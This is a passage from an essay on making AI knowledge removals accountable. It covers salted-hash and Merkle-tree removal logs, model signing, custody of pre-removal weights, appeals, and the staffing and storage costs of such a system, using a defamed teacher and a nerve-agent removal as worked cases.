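If the same company decides on its own to remove its model's knowledge of how to produce a certain nerve agent, it has no requester to protect, and the manager who approves the change is exercising judgment on the public's behalf instead of applying a routine rule. The company therefore has good reason to publish the manager's name and a general explanation straight away. The evidence behind the decision, such as a report showing how well the model explained the process, should go only to the inspector.

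The side effects are kept private in the teacher's case, because a list of harmless questions about her that the model no longer answers could identify her. In the chemistry case they are made public, because chemists and doctors need to know which neighbouring subjects the removal has damaged. The company can describe these subjects broadly, for instance as "pesticide chemistry", since a list of individual reagents might reveal the target.

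If people can see that a model scored high on the tests before the removal, they know the old version is worth looking for. The company should therefore seal the test results until it has withdrawn that version. If it has published the old weights, it can never withdraw them, so the results should stay with the inspector.

The inspector also has more work to do in this case because nobody outside the company has reason to check the removal, whereas the teacher checked the other one herself. The inspector should therefore examine such removals without waiting for a complaint.

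### Fixing an entry without publishing it

A company can hash a text as well as a model's files, but publishing the hash of a name can reveal the name. Although nobody can run the computation backwards, the FTC explains that the same input always gives the same hash, so people can hash likely inputs until they find a match. Such guessing can now recover a US Social Security number from its hash in seconds.

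A removal log would be just as vulnerable, because companies fill in standard forms, which limit what an entry can say. Suppose an entry consists of a name, one of 30 categories and a date in the past year. If there are five million possible people, there are 5,000,000 × 30 × 365, or about 55 billion, possible entries. A computer that tries a billion a second would try them all in under a minute.

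The company can prevent this by adding a salt, which is a long random number, to the text before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same computer would need roughly 10²² years to try them all with a single name.

The company could record the teacher's case in four steps:

1. It gives each of the twelve fields its own salt, and hashes each field together with its salt.
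2. It hashes the twelve results together, which gives one hash for the whole entry.
3. It combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash is left, called the root.
4. It signs the root, adds the date and publishes it, so that other people can keep copies.

Because each field has its own salt, the company can reveal one without revealing the others. It publishes the text and the salt for a public field, and only the hash for a private one. Anyone can then recompute the hash of the entry and confirm that the public fields belong to it. The inspector receives all the other salts, and the company releases the one for the manager's name when it retires version 5.2.1.

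The structure in the third step is called a Merkle tree. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a public log of website certificates and gives an example with seven entries. The hashes of the first four entries are a, b, c and d. The log combines a and b into g, c and d into h, and then g and h into k. The other three entries produce a hash called l in the same way, and the root is the hash of k and l.

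To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the company supplies only c, g and l. The reader does the rest:

- hash the entry to get d;
- hash c and d to get h;
- hash g and h to get k;
- hash k and l, and compare the result with the published root.

If the company had changed one letter of the entry, the last result wouldn't match. The reader learns nothing about the other six entries except a few hashes.

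The proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A log with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels of pairs, so a proof needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the entries' hashes would take up about 34 million bytes.

A simpler method is the hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the one before it. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes this as a way to expose later changes to a log. But to check an early entry against the latest hash, a reader would have to work through every later entry.

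A Merkle tree can also show that the company has only added entries. Suppose the log had four entries in June, with root k, and seven in July. Someone who kept the June root needs only l, the hash covering the three new entries, from the company. If hashing k and l together gives the July root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

### Erasing an entry from the log

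A log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with the teacher's right to have the company delete her data, including its notes on her request. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which address a similar conflict, treat even a salted hash as personal data. But if the company deletes the salt and the original text, nobody should be able to link the hash to her unless the salt has leaked or someone has broken the hashing method. The tree still works after the deletion because it needs only the hash.

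The guidelines also sometimes allow a later entry to correct an earlier one, as the second entry did in her case. They cover blockchains, which are databases that many parties keep copies of, but partly exclude those that a single organization controls. Applying them to a company's log is therefore an inference.

The EDPB advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain, and recommends other tools where people don't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes. A company could partly follow that advice by publishing only the root and the quarterly summary, and giving the hashes of entries to people who need to check them. But fewer outsiders could then watch the log.

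### Website certificates and signed models

A website's certificate is a file that helps a browser check that it has reached the real site. If an issuer gives a certificate to an impostor, the site's real owner may never find out. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers add their certificates to public logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't expect. As Laurie and colleagues point out, the logs don't prevent or detect bad certificates themselves, so someone has to check them.

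They also warn that people can search these logs for website names that would otherwise be hard to find. A removal log with readable entries would expose much more, so the salts matter.

Developers can log AI models in much the same way. Sigstore, an open-source tool, gives a training system a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signature then goes into a public log, which helps a company notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes a model hub that checks signatures automatically and logs every signing, so most users don't have to do anything.

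*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry coalition CoSAI, treats signing as a first step towards tamper-proof records about models. A removal record could likewise be a signed statement attached to the model's hash.

A signature covers only the exact files that the developer signed, but people often run a compressed copy of a model, as the title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) suggests. Compression can also undo a change, as it partly did with R1 1776. The record should therefore include the hash and test results of every compressed copy that the company distributes.

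Signed files don't help people who use a chatbot through a website, because they never see the files. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing each answer together with the version that produced it. The teacher could then have proved which version called her a thief. The proposal is one person's draft, not an agreed standard.

### Entries that the company never made

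The company can prove that it hasn't changed its log, but not that the log is complete. In the example with seven entries, the hashes would still be consistent if the company had carried out seventy removals and recorded only seven.

Certificate Transparency has a partial answer to this problem. Its designers intended browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which gives issuers and site owners a strong reason to log their certificates. For AI models, the thing to refuse would be a release, since a removal doesn't produce a file of its own. Large customers could refuse any release unless the log contained its hash and either a signed list of removals or a signed statement that there were none. A company could still sign a false statement, but a former employee or a comparison of two versions might later expose it.

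A company could also keep two logs, and show the teacher a root that includes her entry and the inspector one that doesn't. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that certificate logs have this weakness. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for a newer system, addresses it by having outside parties check each log and add their own signatures. These parties can also keep copies. For removals, they might be a national library and a rival AI company. They would handle only hashes, so they wouldn't learn anything about the teacher.

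The company could hide the number of entries by padding every monthly batch to, say, 10,000 entries with random numbers, which look the same as salted hashes. The inspector would have to check this padding, because otherwise the company could hide two contradictory versions of a record in it and later reveal whichever suited it.

### Who keeps the old model

An auditor who wants to repeat the company's tests needs the model from before the removal. The hashes in the record can confirm that the file is the right one, even years later. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) suggests a similar check for models that many participants train together, using logged hashes to check whether a restored model matches the recorded removals. But if the old weights contain somebody's personal data, a company that keeps the weights also keeps the data it agreed to delete.

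This may not apply to a claim the model made up. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such a claim's status as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A theft conviction with a date would probably appear factual.

One option is sealed custody, in which the company encrypts the old weights and splits the key with an outside keeper so that neither can open them alone. A log records every opening. This keeps the best evidence and makes it possible to restore what the company removed. But the old weights also contain everything else people have had removed since then, which makes them an attractive target for thieves.

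The company could instead keep the old model only until the time for appeals runs out, perhaps six months. This fits data protection law better. The EDPB says in its blockchain guidelines that personal data must not be kept once its purpose has ended, and that the lifetime of a technical system isn't automatically the right retention period. But people may discover the harm too late. Most of those who needed the Windrush landing cards found out years after the Home Office had destroyed them.

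Keeping only an auditor's signed test results exposes the least data, but nobody could then ask a question the auditor hadn't thought of. If the auditor in the teacher's case had tested only in English, later reviewers couldn't find out how often the old version had made the claim in Irish.

A company might reasonably want to keep a removed branch of chemistry in custody for a long time and delete a private person's data quickly, but the same file contains both. The company could handle the private requests first, then keep the resulting version as the "before" model for the chemistry removal. Any private data that the first step failed to remove would stay in custody too.

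Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) shows that long-term storage is practical. The company promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as it exists, and called this a "small and low-cost first step". Its reasons included research on past models and the possible welfare of the models themselves, but not the review of removals. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

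Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights would help with only some reviews. It doesn't cover a checkpoint that the company used only briefly during training, which may be the only one from before a removal, and it doesn't give outsiders access. It also lasts only as long as the company does. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests committing to a successor who could take over the weights. The commitment also doesn't cover what Anthropic would do if a regulator ordered it to erase one of the models.

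Whoever keeps the old model should limit comparisons with the new one, because these comparisons can harm people who never requested a deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset just by requesting deletions, even if the company retrains perfectly every time. The proof doesn't show that the attack would work on a chatbot, but it is a good reason not to let the public query both versions freely.

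### Who could appeal, and what they could get

Outside appeals can be slow. After ChatGPT produced a false murder story, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken over the case, which was still pending about 20 months after the complaint. A company should therefore hear appeals itself, with a short deadline, before they go to anyone else.

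| Who appeals | Likely ground | Who decides after the company | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | The claim still appears, or true facts have disappeared too | Data protection authority or court | Correction |
| Somebody with the same name | The chatbot now declines questions about them | Data protection authority or court | Correction |
| A newspaper that reported a conviction | The claim was true and readers need it | Independent panel | Restoration |
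| A chemist | The model has lost harmless chemistry | Independent panel | Partial restoration, or access for vetted users |
| A historians' association | The company had no good reason to remove an event | Independent panel | Restoration or notice |

Existing law gives recourse mainly to the teacher, and perhaps to her namesake if the chatbot gets the namesake's data wrong. The panel is hypothetical, and a law or an agreement between companies would have to create it.

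The newspaper also can't appeal a mistaken removal if the entry is private. For example, a man who really was convicted could send the company forged documents, and the company could remove the conviction as a false claim. The panel could appoint someone to read a sample of the private entries and argue on readers' behalf, as a newspaper would. This person could recheck the documents if the company still had them.

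How easily the company can restore knowledge depends on how it removed it. It can switch off a filter or switch a module back on. If it used fine-tuning, going back to the old checkpoint would also undo every later update, including other people's removals. In most cases the company would have to teach the model the subject again from published sources and compare the result with the old test scores. It would have to do the same for material it filtered out before training.

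A notice is less than many people would want, but it is always technically possible. For the historians, it might tell users that the developer has limited what the model can say about this event. Tonkin and Tourte's *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* cites a study whose participants complained that companies changed their language models without justification. Even a dated notice without details would help some researchers, because they could tell which of their results came before the change.

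### The cost of keeping records

No AI company seems to have published what it spends to handle a removal request. Mishandling even a few hundred requests can lead to a fine. Rijo (2026), in *CNIL fines EXTIA 300,000 euros over 204 mishandled erasure requests*, reports that France's data protection authority fined a consultancy with 2,000 staff for answering 204 requests late or not at all. The company had not changed its practice after two formal reminders.

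Suppose an AI company receives 5,000 requests a month, and a case like the teacher's takes four hours of staff time. That makes 20,000 hours, or about 143 full-time staff working 140 hours a month each. If the company applied a standing rule and had software run the tests and fill in the form, a person might need only ten minutes per case, and six staff would be enough. Another nine could examine 300 random cases in full. If they found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1 percent. All these times are guesses, but automating the routine cases clearly saves far more time than the checking takes.

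At two kilobytes each, 5,000 entries take up only ten megabytes. Old models are much bigger. One with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes, so keeping a separate copy for every request would take 10,000 terabytes a month. The company would have to handle requests in batches. Wang and colleagues note that a single unlearning run can serve several people. But batching makes it hard to tell which removal caused a side effect. Someone a chatbot calls a thief also shouldn't have to wait for the next batch, so the company might need a temporary filter.

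Someone also has to read the log. In interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Sigstore users saw its public log as a major advantage but mentioned the manual effort of monitoring it. One warned that companies must be "careful who it's transparent to at what [time]".

Archivists have argued about the same burden in a discussion on the newsletter metaarchivist. One participant asks what evidence of deliberate forgetting anyone needs beyond the disposal authority and perhaps the reasons for it, since archives rarely have enough money to look after what they keep. Another agrees that nobody should have to document every destroyed item, but wants a machine-readable link between disposal decisions and the surviving records. The National Archives' general schedules already cover AI records by category.

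An AI company could follow this pattern by publishing one entry for each standing rule, with the number of removals and the error rate from its random checks. Each removal outside these rules would get a full entry. If there were 20 of these a month and each took 40 hours, the company would need about six more staff. Everyone who made a request would still get a short receipt with the salts and the proof for their own entry, because a monthly total would not have been enough for the teacher's appeal.
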